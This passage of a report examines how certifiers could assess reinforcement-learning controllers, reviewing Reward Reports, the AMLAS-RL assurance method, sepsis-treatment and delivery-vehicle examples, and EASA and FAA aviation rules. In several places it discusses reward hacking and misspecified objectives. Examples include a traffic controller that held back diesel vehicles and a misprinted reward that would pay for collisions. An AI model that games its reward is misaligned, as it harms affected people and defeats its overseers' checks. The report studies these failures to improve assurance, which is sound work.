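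No road authority would accept that. The report correctly describes the constant term as discouraging collisions but includes no assessment of how strongly it does so. The fault is easy to find because the formula, weights, discount factor and step length all appear in one document. Readers of most of the self-driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined would have had to write to the authors before they could do the same calculation.

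### Eight hundred metres, one hour and two minutes

The Project Flow report is less clear about the horizon. It uses "planning horizon" for both the length of simulated road, which the team extended from 500 to 800 metres, and the duration of a simulation run. The discount factor, γ, appears separately under the algorithm details, with a note that rewards lose half their weight after about 700 steps, or slightly over two minutes. The changelog records no change to γ, but a reader who learned from it that the planning horizon had been too short might easily think the team had raised γ.

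The report's figures for episode length are also inconsistent. It gives an episode as one hour, or 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, but an hour contains 18,000 such steps. The note on the discount factor is consistent with the step length, so either the step count is wrong or an episode lasts six minutes. If it lasts six minutes, it matters how the training code handles the timeout, which the report does not describe. Treating the timeout as a real ending would lower the tolerated interval between collisions from 13 minutes to about nine.

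The formula for the simulated human drivers is also wrong as printed. It gives a stationary driver a desired gap of zero to the vehicle ahead, and it gives a driver closing in on a slower car a shorter desired gap than a driver who is not closing in. The report mentions that the team calibrated the model to local traffic but includes none of the calibrated values. As with ACAS X, a certifier would need the code to repeat the work.

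### Ten weeks of diesel traffic

The report properly documents one rejected alternative. After the trial began in January 2021, the controller earned less reward on the real road than in simulation. The team considered changing the parameters of the simulated drivers or lengthening the simulated road. They chose the longer road because Caltrans engineers judged the driver parameters to be representative, based on data collected in 2019. A certifier could check this reason against the traffic data.

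The report omits other alternatives. It names the learning algorithm, TRPO, but does not mention whether the team tried others. Its only explanation for the weights is that the stakeholders agreed on them. It justifies a learned policy on the grounds that roadworks, debris and lane closures are hard to model, but does not compare the controller with ordinary ramp signals, which it describes as functionally similar. The only counterfactual specification is a 1,400-metre circular road, where the team first tested the policy. Performance fell only a little after the move to the freeway model, but the report gives no figures.

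The changelog tells the most instructive part of the story:

| Date in 2021 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Caltrans reports that the controller holds back diesel vehicles near the exit | Two new measures to monitor, no change to the reward or simulator |
| 15 May | Officials note a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit | No substantial change |
| 12 June | Residents complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles in nearby streets | Emergency meeting, new taskforce |

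This is exogenous feedback, since drivers changed their routes in response to the controller. The dates show that officials knew of the fault for ten weeks before they acted. They had decided against a change in April because accidents had not increased and no drivers had complained. A certifier would learn from this how the operator responds to warnings.

The certifier would still not know what caused the fault. The simulated drivers may have accelerated faster than heavy vehicles can, in which case the simulator needs more realistic vehicles. Or the policy may have learned that holding back slow vehicles helps the rest of the traffic, in which case the reward needs a new term. The report proposes changing the training environment without establishing which of these caused the fault.

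The update triggers did not help either, because none has a numerical threshold. They include collisions, new laws, staff changes in the city departments and any "significant" shift in the monitored measures. In May, officials described the fall in diesel traffic as significant but left the system unchanged.

Parts of the report also contradict each other. One passage dates the first record of the diesel fault to version 0.3, but the changelog dates it to version 0.4. The list of monitored measures in version 0.6 omits the two diesel measures added in April. The changelog lists an update to a section on computing resources, but the report has no such section. The agreed schedule implies three retrainings by June, but the changelog lists only the one in February, so a certifier could not tell exactly which policy was controlling traffic on a given day.

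These are small errors in an example that perhaps nobody checked as carefully as a real safety document. Still, they show that a living document needs version control. Developers could prevent most of the contradictions by generating the list of measures, the step count and the retraining dates from the training software itself.

### Reports on three real systems

The other examples describe existing systems, and Gilbert and colleagues relied largely on published material for them. For BlenderBot 3, they also corresponded with the designers. Their report on the chatbot notes that Meta had not published a retraining schedule or decided which of several goals took priority, and that users gave a positive rating to only about 4 per cent of messages from the largest version. The ratings, which feed into later training, may make the chatbot look considerably better than it is if people rate only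 exceptionally good or bad replies.

The report on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, has more gaps. The fields for limitations and for the validity of the evaluation are blank, and the answer on engineering tricks is "Not documented". A certifier can use these gaps to decide what to request from the developer.

MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, has the best-documented objective of the three. It ranks films by

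0.9 × rank(predicted rating) + 0.1 × rank(recent popularity),

where rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Popularity can therefore make up for a difference of at most 0.11 in the rating rank. With some 30,000 films evenly spaced, the most popular film could overtake about 3,300 films that the user would probably like more. The report gives a reason for including popularity, which is that tests showed it made users more satisfied. It also states that the horizon is a single step and defends this on the ground that the site does not aim to change what people watch.

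The MovieLens changelog covers real events from 1997 to 2015. The report explains, for example, that the site stopped requiring new users to rate 15 films because this took them 6.8 minutes on average and 12.6 per cent never finished. The ranking ignored popularity until version 4.0, but only the section on performance metrics mentions this change, which is the most important one for a certifier. The changelog entry for version 4.0 lists the new interface, the film database and the choice of recommendation models, so a reader who relied on the changelog would not know that the objective had changed.

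### Whether a certifier could rely on one

A Reward Report sets no standard that a system must meet. The template has a field for such standards, but the developers fill it in themselves. For MovieLens the entry is "N/A", and for the traffic controller it is the average state of the traffic before the trial, without figures. A developer could fill in every field truthfully and still describe an unacceptable system, as the 13-minute collision rate shows.

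The template also does not require an independent audit, although the policy paper argues that Reward Reports would make design choices auditable by third parties. In the Project Flow example, Caltrans operates the controller and decides whether to include public comments in later versions. City departments provide some outside scrutiny by reviewing the system every six weeks, but the report does not mention whether they have anyone able to examine a reward function.

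The proposal also doesn't require anyone to publish, which only law or contract can do. Lambert observes in *Deep RL Course* that the companies behind some of the most influential systems are largely unregulated, so the burden of documenting those systems falls on the public. Outsiders can compile what a company has released, but they can't list the reward functions it tried and dropped.

Developers have a reason not to be candid in these reports. In the policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues hope that the reports will act as "design receipts" and help injured people show that a harm was foreseeable. A company that writes down why it rejected a safer reward function may therefore be creating evidence that a future claimant could use against it. Its lawyers would probably advise it to be vague, unless a regulator required the entry or a certifier could read it in confidence.

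US law has required environmental impact statements for major projects since 1970. According to Mehta and colleagues, officials had to answer every public comment, which opened up their decisions, but the statements often ended up justifying a project's effects instead of making anyone accountable for them. A Reward Report written by a developer could also end up justifying a system's effects.

Mehta and colleagues also concede that Reward Reports fall short of tracking a system's performance on key measures over time. They suggest adding standard tests, such as HELM, which scores language models on seven measures including accuracy, bias and efficiency. In the traffic example, a table of diesel vehicles per hour for each version would have been far more useful than the word "significant".

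On the project's website, Gilbert and colleagues describe the document as, at a minimum, an opportunity for practitioners to deliberate on open questions, including how well the framework suits different applications. The template serves that aim well because it prompts developers to give reasons that most technical papers omit. For certification, it would need required fields for the whole problem specification and for rejected rewards, measured results for each version, and someone other than the developer to check them.

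The four examples do not show whether developers can keep such a report up to date. Only Project Flow's changelog is written as a running record of successive reports, and its deployment is imaginary. Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed the history of MovieLens from a published account, the BlenderBot 3 report had no revisions to record as of January 2023, and the MuZero changelog is empty.

The paper does not test whether a Reward Report helps reviewers find faults. An experiment to test this would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant known faults in several simulated controllers, such as a short horizon or a weak collision penalty, and give all the reviewers the trained policies and test results. Half would also receive a Reward Report. Researchers could compare how many faults each group found and how long they took. They could then repeat the experiment with vague or incomplete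 reports to see which fields made a difference.

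## AMLAS-RL, an assurance method from the University of York

A method from the University of York makes developers set requirements for their system and lets other people test it. Reward Reports do neither, although developers use them to explain their objective. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in stages, alongside its development. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning and named the result AMLAS-RL.

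Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, such as street photographs in which people have marked the pedestrians. Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links a claim to the narrower claims and evidence supporting it. The guidance supplies a pattern for each argument, which developers fill in with their own documents.

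The main claim in the model-learning stage is that the developers created the model suitably. Test results support part of this claim. The rest depends on a model development log, in which the developers must "document and justify all key decisions made during the learning process" and explain how those decisions affect performance or robustness. In one sample entry, the developers explain that they set a threshold to keep the number of false alarms below a limit.

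The argument covers only the learned component. The component's safety requirements come from the safety analysis of the whole system, and their correctness is an explicit assumption of the argument. A certifier therefore also needs the wider safety case.

### Plans in place of datasets

AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages. The table lists each stage's main documents, except the arguments, and what a certifier could learn from them about the objective.

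| Stage | Documents | What a certifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Which harms the objective should cover |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can use | Which requirements conflict with the task |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification, training plan, internal test plan, verification plan | How episodes start and end |
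| 4. Model learning | Development log, trained policy, internal test results | Reward and cost functions, reasons for choices |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and log | How the policy behaves in difficult situations |
| 6. Deployment | Log of erroneous behaviour, integration test results | Whether reward hacking shows up in the complete system |

Most of the adaptation is in Stage 3. In supervised learning, developers train on one dataset and compare candidate models on another, and then a separate team verifies the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues replace the datasets with plans. The training plan covers the simulator, how episodes run and how the developers will track progress. The internal test plan describes how they will test their candidates. An independent team writes the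 verification plan to find out when the policy fails. The developers do not see this plan while they build the system.

For supervised learning, Hawkins and colleagues explain that verification data is kept from developers because those who can see it are likely to work around particular samples instead of making the model work in general. The guidance says that how independent the verification team should be from the developers depends on how critical the model is, and suggests that the two teams may need to belong to different organisations. An outside certifier could do the verification team's job, though a team inside the developer's company would not count as an outside certifier.

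AMLAS also requires developers to consider whether their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues apply these properties to simulators. A simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the conditions of use and supply sensor readings like those the finished system will receive. The policy must also encounter different situations often enough during training. In the CoinRun experiment, checking for completeness could have revealed the coin's fixed position before training.

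### Where the reward function enters the log

Developers design the reward function in Stage 4. Imrie and colleagues consider it paramount to record this function in the development log, along with the cost function if there is a separate one. Their main justification is that the record helps the developers. If the policy turns out to hack the reward, the log may help them discover that their safety requirements were too vague to guide the design of a good reward function.

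The team may train several candidate policies, each with its own reward function, and compare them under the internal test plan. These tests count events such as arrivals and collisions, so the team can compare policies fairly even when their rewards are on different scales. A table of every candidate's reward formula and test results would give a certifier much of what an entry for a dropped reward should contain.

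However, AMLAS-RL does not explicitly require such a table. Stage 4 passes the best candidate forward, and Imrie and colleagues set no rule for keeping the formulas of the others. The general duty to justify key decisions arguably covers the choice between two rewards, but a developer could meet it with one sentence about the chosen reward.

The record of the horizon is also incomplete. The training plan covers how episodes end, but AMLAS-RL does not specifically require developers to record the discount factor, the length of a time step or the treatment of timeouts. Developers write the training plan before they design the reward, even though the reward influences which situations the policy explores during training. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between the two stages and leave it for future work.

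### A delivery vehicle with energy for 250 steps

The paper illustrates the method with a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions. The policy receives 48 sensor readings, one in each of 16 directions for each of the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does.

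A hazard analysis found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and that staff who recover a damaged vehicle would be in danger. This led to three requirements:

- The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

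Training episodes end when the vehicle arrives, collides or has driven for 500 steps. The training plan allows twice as many steps as the energy supply does, so that the vehicle explores more. The developers chose the learning algorithm DDPG because it suits continuous inputs and actions. They planned an initial 500 training episodes, based on earlier experience.

The verification team planned 500 missions with random positions and 250 that start between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It ran another 5,000 missions to build a simplified statistical model, which describes each moment by the stage of the journey, the energy left, and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team used these 5,000 missions to estimate the probability of moving from each state to the next. The program PRISM then calculated how likely a mission is to end in an arrival or a collision.

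| Measure | Requirement | Internal test (1,000 missions) | Random verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every test except those near the obstacle, where it failed two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to Stage 3 to reconsider all three plans, but do not report a second round. The verification team would need new hidden tests for that round because the developers would already know about the starts near the obstacle.

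### Two missions above the limit

The vehicle's results were so close to the requirement that chance alone could account for all of the differences. In the internal test it reached the goal in 602 missions, two more than required. In the random verification it succeeded in 304, four more than required, and near the obstacle in 144, six too few. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is about three percentage points for 1,000 missions and six for 250. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would reach the goal at least 602 times in more than a fifth of such internal tests.

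A certifier should therefore not accept the 60.2 per cent as proof that the vehicle meets its requirement, or the 57.6 per cent as proof that it fails near obstacles. Imrie and colleagues compare the averages with the limits without setting a confidence level. The model-checking result adds less than it seems to, because it comes from the same policy in the same kind of random layouts. The collision requirement has a more comfortable margin, at least in the random tests.

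The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average over many missions. If the vehicle spent 7 steps in the zones on each of four missions and 50 on a fifth, the average would be 15.6 and the vehicle would pass, despite breaking the limit on the fifth mission. The model checking also uses an average. A certifier would need to know the share of missions that exceeded the limit, which the paper doesn't report.

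The published figures also show a fault that the requirements allow. Every internal test mission ended with the vehicle arriving, colliding or running out of energy, so about 32 per cent must have run out of energy. Successful missions took only 89 steps on average, so even a slightly slow vehicle would have had plenty of time to arrive. Most of the vehicles that ran out of energy were therefore probably stuck or wandering.

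### The reward as printed

An outside certifier who turned to the objective would find this reward for each step:

Rₜ = rₜ − cₜ, with rₜ = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ).

D is evidently the distance to the goal, so rₜ rewards progress. The cost cₜ is −0.1 when the vehicle is in an unsafe zone and −10 when it hits the obstacle. Because the formula subtracts these negative costs, as printed it adds 0.1 to the reward for every step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Without discounting, a vehicle could accumulate a reward of about 60 by staying in an unsafe zone for almost all 500 steps and then driving into the obstacle.

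The trained vehicle, however, reached the goal in about 60 per cent of the random missions and collided in fewer than 8 per cent, so very probably the minus signs are a misprint and the software subtracts positive costs. Only the code could confirm this, and Imrie and colleagues refer readers to a GitHub repository for details of the models.

Several other passages also need correction or explanation.

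| Passage in the paper | What it literally means | What the authors probably intended |
|---|---|---|
| β is "a discount factor" | β reduces the weight of later rewards | β scales the reward for progress |
| Arrival check: state 2 in at least 60% of missions | State 2 is a collision, so most missions must crash | At least 60% of missions arrive |
| Collision check: state 3 in at most 10% of missions | State 3 is arrival, so few missions may succeed | At most 10% of missions collide |
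| Third requirement: no collision "with probability of 0.1" | The vehicle avoids a collision one time in ten | It collides no more than one time in ten |
| 7.56% collisions in 1,000 missions | 75.6 collisions | A different number of missions, or a wrong digit |
| Verification results for a "vase" | The vehicle hit a vase | It hit the obstacle |

The swapped labels cannot have produced the reported result, because with 60.4 per cent arrivals and 5.8 per cent collisions, the vehicle would fail both checks as printed. The state definitions also overlap. The condition for ordinary travel is only that the vehicle has not reached the goal, which is also true in an unsafe zone or during a collision.

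These errors probably did not affect the test results, which are based on counts of what the vehicle did. But they occur in the lines that define the objective and the requirements, which a certifier depends on most. AMLAS-RL could reduce the risk of such errors by requiring the log to include the reward as code, exported from the version used to train the policy.

### What the corrected reward leaves out

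Ignoring any discount, the progress rewards add up to β times the distance covered, and the formula has no bonus for arriving. If the costs have the right signs, the average mission in the internal test would have lost about 1.6 points for time in unsafe zones and 0.8 for collisions. A vehicle that stands still outside the zones would lose nothing. If the goal is two metres away, driving at this level of performance scores higher than standing still only if β exceeds about 1.2, even if every mission covers the full distance.

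Imrie and colleagues give no value for β, so a reader can't tell whether a third of the missions ran out of energy because training ended too early or because standing still earned more reward in some layouts.

The objective does not include the energy limit either. The policy has no sensor for the remaining energy, the reward has no term for it, and training episodes continue past step 250. Only the discount factor could make faster progress score higher. At γ = 1, covering the distance in 400 steps scores as much as covering it in 100, whereas at γ = 0.99 a metre of progress at step 300 counts for only 5 per cent of its full value. The paper does not give γ or the length of a step in seconds, or explain how training handles the timeout at step 500.

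The penalty for unsafe zones increases by the same amount with each step in them, including the 21st, although the hazard analysis treats 20 steps as the limit. A collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in the zones. The log in the example contains no reason for this ratio.

Imrie and colleagues mention an alternative, the constrained Markov decision process, where training maximises the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold. The developers could have set the threshold at 20 steps instead of choosing a weight for them. This would still have limited only the average number of steps, but it would have brought the objective closer to the requirement. A certifier would want to know whether the developers tried this and dropped it or never considered it. The example has only one reward function and one trained policy, so it does not show how AMLAS-RL would record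 such a choice.

### Earlier assurance cases

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) set out an early safety argument for systems that keep learning after deployment. The main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on the claims that its present configuration is safe, that it can change its own behaviour safely, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. Bragg and Habli regard the choice of reward and cost as critical, because an overcautious choice could remove most of the benefit of learning and a lax one could greatly increase the risk. The argument includes no actual reward function and no evidence, which they place outside the paper's scope, so a certifier could use it to plan questions but not to assess a product.

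The AI Clinician is a learned policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient survived for 90 days. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to this policy. With help from expert clinicians, they defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each of these decisions.

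| Who decided | Hazardous decisions among 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| AI Clinician with penalties | 18,929 |

The safety analysis led the researchers to change the reward, and the new policy recommended about 6 per cent fewer hazardous decisions than the original. Two of them had earlier studied another hazard of learned sepsis treatment, sudden changes in the vasopressor dose, and redesigned the model to limit them.

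Festor and colleagues also explain why they set the penalty at 30 points. They found by trial and error that this was necessary and sufficient to change the policy. The explanation makes the penalty easier to assess than the weights in the vehicle example, but it relates the number to the training process rather than to the harm the decisions cause. A certifier would want to see how the policy behaved under smaller and larger penalties.

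The evidence for greater safety is moderate, because it comes from hospital records and no patient received the treatments the new policy recommended. Clinicians may also have had good reasons for some of the decisions labelled hazardous, for example when they kept blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage. In such cases the penalty would discourage correct treatment. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave data management and testing in the field to other work.

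A later safety case, in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), covers a controller for the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car for teaching and research. Other researchers had already trained the controller to cross a junction without traffic lights, in an indoor area with at most four cars. Sivakumar used the AMLAS stages for scoping, safety requirements and deployment, but omitted the model-learning stage and its development log. The safety case names and describes the learning algorithm but does not state the reward function.

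Sivakumar concludes that AMLAS can be applied to a component that already exists. This is true of the requirements and some of the tests, but someone who arrives after training cannot log the team's decisions as they are made. The requirements are also open to doubt because they were written after the results were published. One requires the car to avoid collisions with a success rate of at least 96 per cent, and a certifier would have to ask whether that figure came from a judgement about acceptable risk or from the results.

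In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) found safety cases for reinforcement learning hard to construct. They proposed another framework, SAFE-RL, and demonstrated it on three small-drone applications.

None of these projects reports submitting its safety case to a certifier or having it accepted. The delivery vehicle failed its own verification, and Festor and colleagues describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that its designers never meant for use on patients as it stands. Hawkins and colleagues offer AMLAS only as guidance to use alongside each industry's standards, so a developer who follows it still needs a certifier whose rules accept this kind of argument.

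## European aviation rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves civil aircraft designs in Europe and drafts the technical rules. It has published guidance on machine learning since 2021 and proposed its first rules on the subject in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and leaves controllers that learn from a reward to a later extension with no set date.

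### Levels of AI and levels of risk

EASA sorts AI applications into four levels by how much they leave for people to do. EASA (2026) described these levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, lists the sub-levels.

| Level | What the system does | Sub-levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | |
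| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | 1A general assistance, 1B help with decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | 2A cooperation, 2B collaboration |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A people can override it, 3B they cannot |

A learned controller that moves an aircraft's control surfaces under a pilot's supervision would be Level 2, and one that flies a drone without human supervision would be Level 3.

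Aviation engineers also grade equipment and software by the harm a failure could do. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, and levels B, C and D require progressively less evidence. EASA will at first accept learned components only below level B, and only if developers trained them offline by supervised learning, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025). The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace.

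These limits exclude a safety-critical controller trained by reinforcement learning, both because of how it learned and because of what its failure could do. If EASA accepted reinforcement learning now, the first policies it approved would probably give advice, for example on cruising altitude, rather than fly the aircraft.

### A second V

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V, with the left side running down from whole-system requirements to code and the right side running up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. Ordinary aviation software standards rely on tracing each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace the weights of a neural network this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that coverage, a standard measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised, also stops being useful. A single input exercises every neuron to some degree,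 so one test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

EASA and Daedalean, a start-up in Zurich, therefore added a second V for the learning. EASA expected the resulting W-shaped cycle to become a key enabler for approving machine learning in safety-critical systems. The steps, as shown in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), are roughly these:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the larger system.
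2. They collect and prepare the data.
3. They plan the learning process.
4. They train the model.
5. They verify the learning process.
6. They convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. They verify the converted model and integrate it.
8. They verify the data and the learning independently.
9. They check the finished component, and then the system, against the requirements.

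EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the work that should give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. This work should also give adequate confidence that the machine learning component meets its requirements and copes with unfamiliar or disturbed inputs.

### The records behind a learned component

The main guidance is a 283-page concept paper that EASA published in March 2024 as Issue 02. It is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in the documents that set the terms of individual certification projects. One of its worked examples is a visual landing guidance system. Such a system might use supervised learning on pictures in which people have marked the runway.

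The paper numbers its objectives, with DM for data management and LM for learning management. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise several of them:

| Objectives | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Quality requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verification against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Suitable performance measures, and results on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
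| LM-03 | Identification of the training hardware and software, and their qualification if the safety argument relies on them |
| LM-04 | Measurable limits on how far performance could fall on new inputs |
| LM-06 | A record of any change between the trained model and the one on the aircraft, with evidence that behaviour does not degrade |

Developers should also document the entire process so that an auditor can trace each version of a model from the raw data through the training runs to the aircraft. For a learned controller, the reward function and discount factor are inputs to the training runs, so a broad reading of this duty would cover them. But an auditor who works backwards from the delivered model reaches only the reward function that produced it, and could miss those the team tried and dropped.

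Authorities are the readers of these records, and the conference paper suggests questions they could ask developers, including how they selected and labelled their datasets, what evidence covers abnormal conditions, and what documentation and audit access the authority needs. The questions cover the task that the system should support but not what the training process rewarded, although the conference took place three months after EASA published its first draft guidance on reinforcement learning. EASA offers the list only as a starting point for discussion.

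### What NPA 2025-07 leaves out

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The group that helped develop the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

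The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and applies to supervised learning and to unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabeled data. EASA intends to extend it later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The consultation was due to last three months but did not close until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses to the comments by 10 September.

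Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. It would write the general framework into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. In September, Ryan still described this proposal as forthcoming. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment. They also base the task on the 2024 concept paper, so the second proposal may not cover reinforcement learning.

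Guidance has developed faster than the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. Waller's timetable in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* puts Issue 03 and the rulemaking in the same phase, from 2024 to 2027. Neither the timetable nor the draft's announcement sets a date for binding rules on reinforcement learning.

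According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the opening chapters, the draft apparently covers whether the training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative. Learned controllers need this check, which would cover the scenarios a simulator supplies. The final version will be much more useful to certifiers if it also requires documentation of the reward function and the horizon.

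The same summary describes a proposed credit that could lower the required assurance level by one for systems that make flying safer overall. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would do little for a primary flight controller.

### Caution from two directions

Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's staged approach to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. They add that EASA concentrates on supervised learning because industry uses it widely and understands it better. EASA told Halldale that it limits how critical an AI system may be and excludes learning in service so that innovation can develop within manageable boundaries.

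EASA's proposed ban on learning in service would help certifiers considerably, because a certified policy would stay the same until the next approved change. Developers would train offline and introduce every new version through a documented change process. This would address Gilbert and colleagues' concern about policies that change after someone has examined them.

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, of Delft University of Technology, argue that the existing framework offers no adequate way to show that reinforcement learning systems comply, and therefore no legal basis for using them safely in air transport. They propose certification requirements designed for these systems. The draft Issue 03, which came after their paper, addresses part of their criticism, but their point about binding rules still applies.

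The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as granting AI systems even limited operational authority. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or follow their inputs, processing and decisions. A documented reward function would only partly satisfy this demand, because it explains what training favoured but not why the network took a particular action on a particular flight.

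Approval of the more autonomous systems may be many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at Level 3B in 2050.

### ED-324 and the FAA

Aviation regulators usually recognise each other's approvals based on shared industry standards. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE is writing one for machine learning (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). The committee drew on AMLAS and other guidance, and uses a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. In 2025 it planned the first release for mid-2026. That release would cover only assurance levels C and D because members had not agreed on guidance for A and B.

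The draft also assumes that developers have datasets. Under it, developers define quality criteria, collect and prepare the data, and divide the data into training, validation and test sets. A controller that generates its own experience in a simulator has no fixed dataset to divide.

EASA feared that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and the FAA objected that the draft concentrated on the development process instead of evaluating the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, companies would have to certify twice, and that the cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They have an interest in the outcome because their employers would bear that cost, but the duplication would be real.

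The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 and has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing. It starts with learned systems in low-criticality functions. If existing methods are inadequate, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones in an issue paper, a document that sets out how a particular project will show compliance.

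Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function had the low assurance level D and used a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA a white paper that described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and procedure (including tools and parameter choices), and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper on this basis. Cofer works for Collins, so this is the applicant's account, but it shows that a developer can give a regulator a record of its training choices before any rule requires one.

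The FAA has also described properties of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements, including how closely its output matches the expected output in the data, its expected error, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Testers can measure a learned controller's sensitivity directly. But the first two properties can only be measured if each input has a known correct output, which a reward function doesn't provide. Applicants therefore still need to document the objective, even if the finished product is what gets judged, as the FAA prefers.

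Test flights can take place long before certification. On 22 September 2026, Dassault Aviation announced that it had flown two AI algorithms on a Rafale fighter, one from its own engineers and one developed with Thales, according to Shephard Media's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds*. The term "AI algorithm" does not always mean a learned policy. Military aircraft also fall outside EASA's rules, and clearance for a test flight is narrower than a certificate because it covers only particular flights by a particular crew. A reliable override could in principle justify such a flight even if nobody had documented a reward function.

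### From labels to rewards

The table below is this report's own analysis, not EASA guidance. It pairs four requirements from the 2024 objectives with what a learned flight controller might need instead. The last row covers choices that have no counterpart in supervised learning.

| Requirement in 2024 | Runway detector | Learned flight controller |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (DM-07, DM-08) | Runway positions marked by people | Reward function with its weights and reasons |
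| Independent, realistic data (LM-02, LM-05) | Pictures that played no part in training | Flights from hidden starting conditions, scored on measures outside the reward |
| Identified training environment (LM-03) | Computers and software libraries | The same, plus the simulator |
| Limits on errors with new inputs (LM-04) | Calculated from independent pictures | Calculated from independent flights |
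| None | | Discount factor, step length, rules for ending an episode |

A reward function replaces both the labels and the loss function, the formula that scores a supervised model's errors during training. A reviewer can check an image's label by looking at the image, but a reward has no correct answer to check it against, and its effect depends on how it adds up over a flight. Reviewers would therefore have to compare whole flights instead of checking for correct labels, similar to how Knox and colleagues compared crashing with staying parked.

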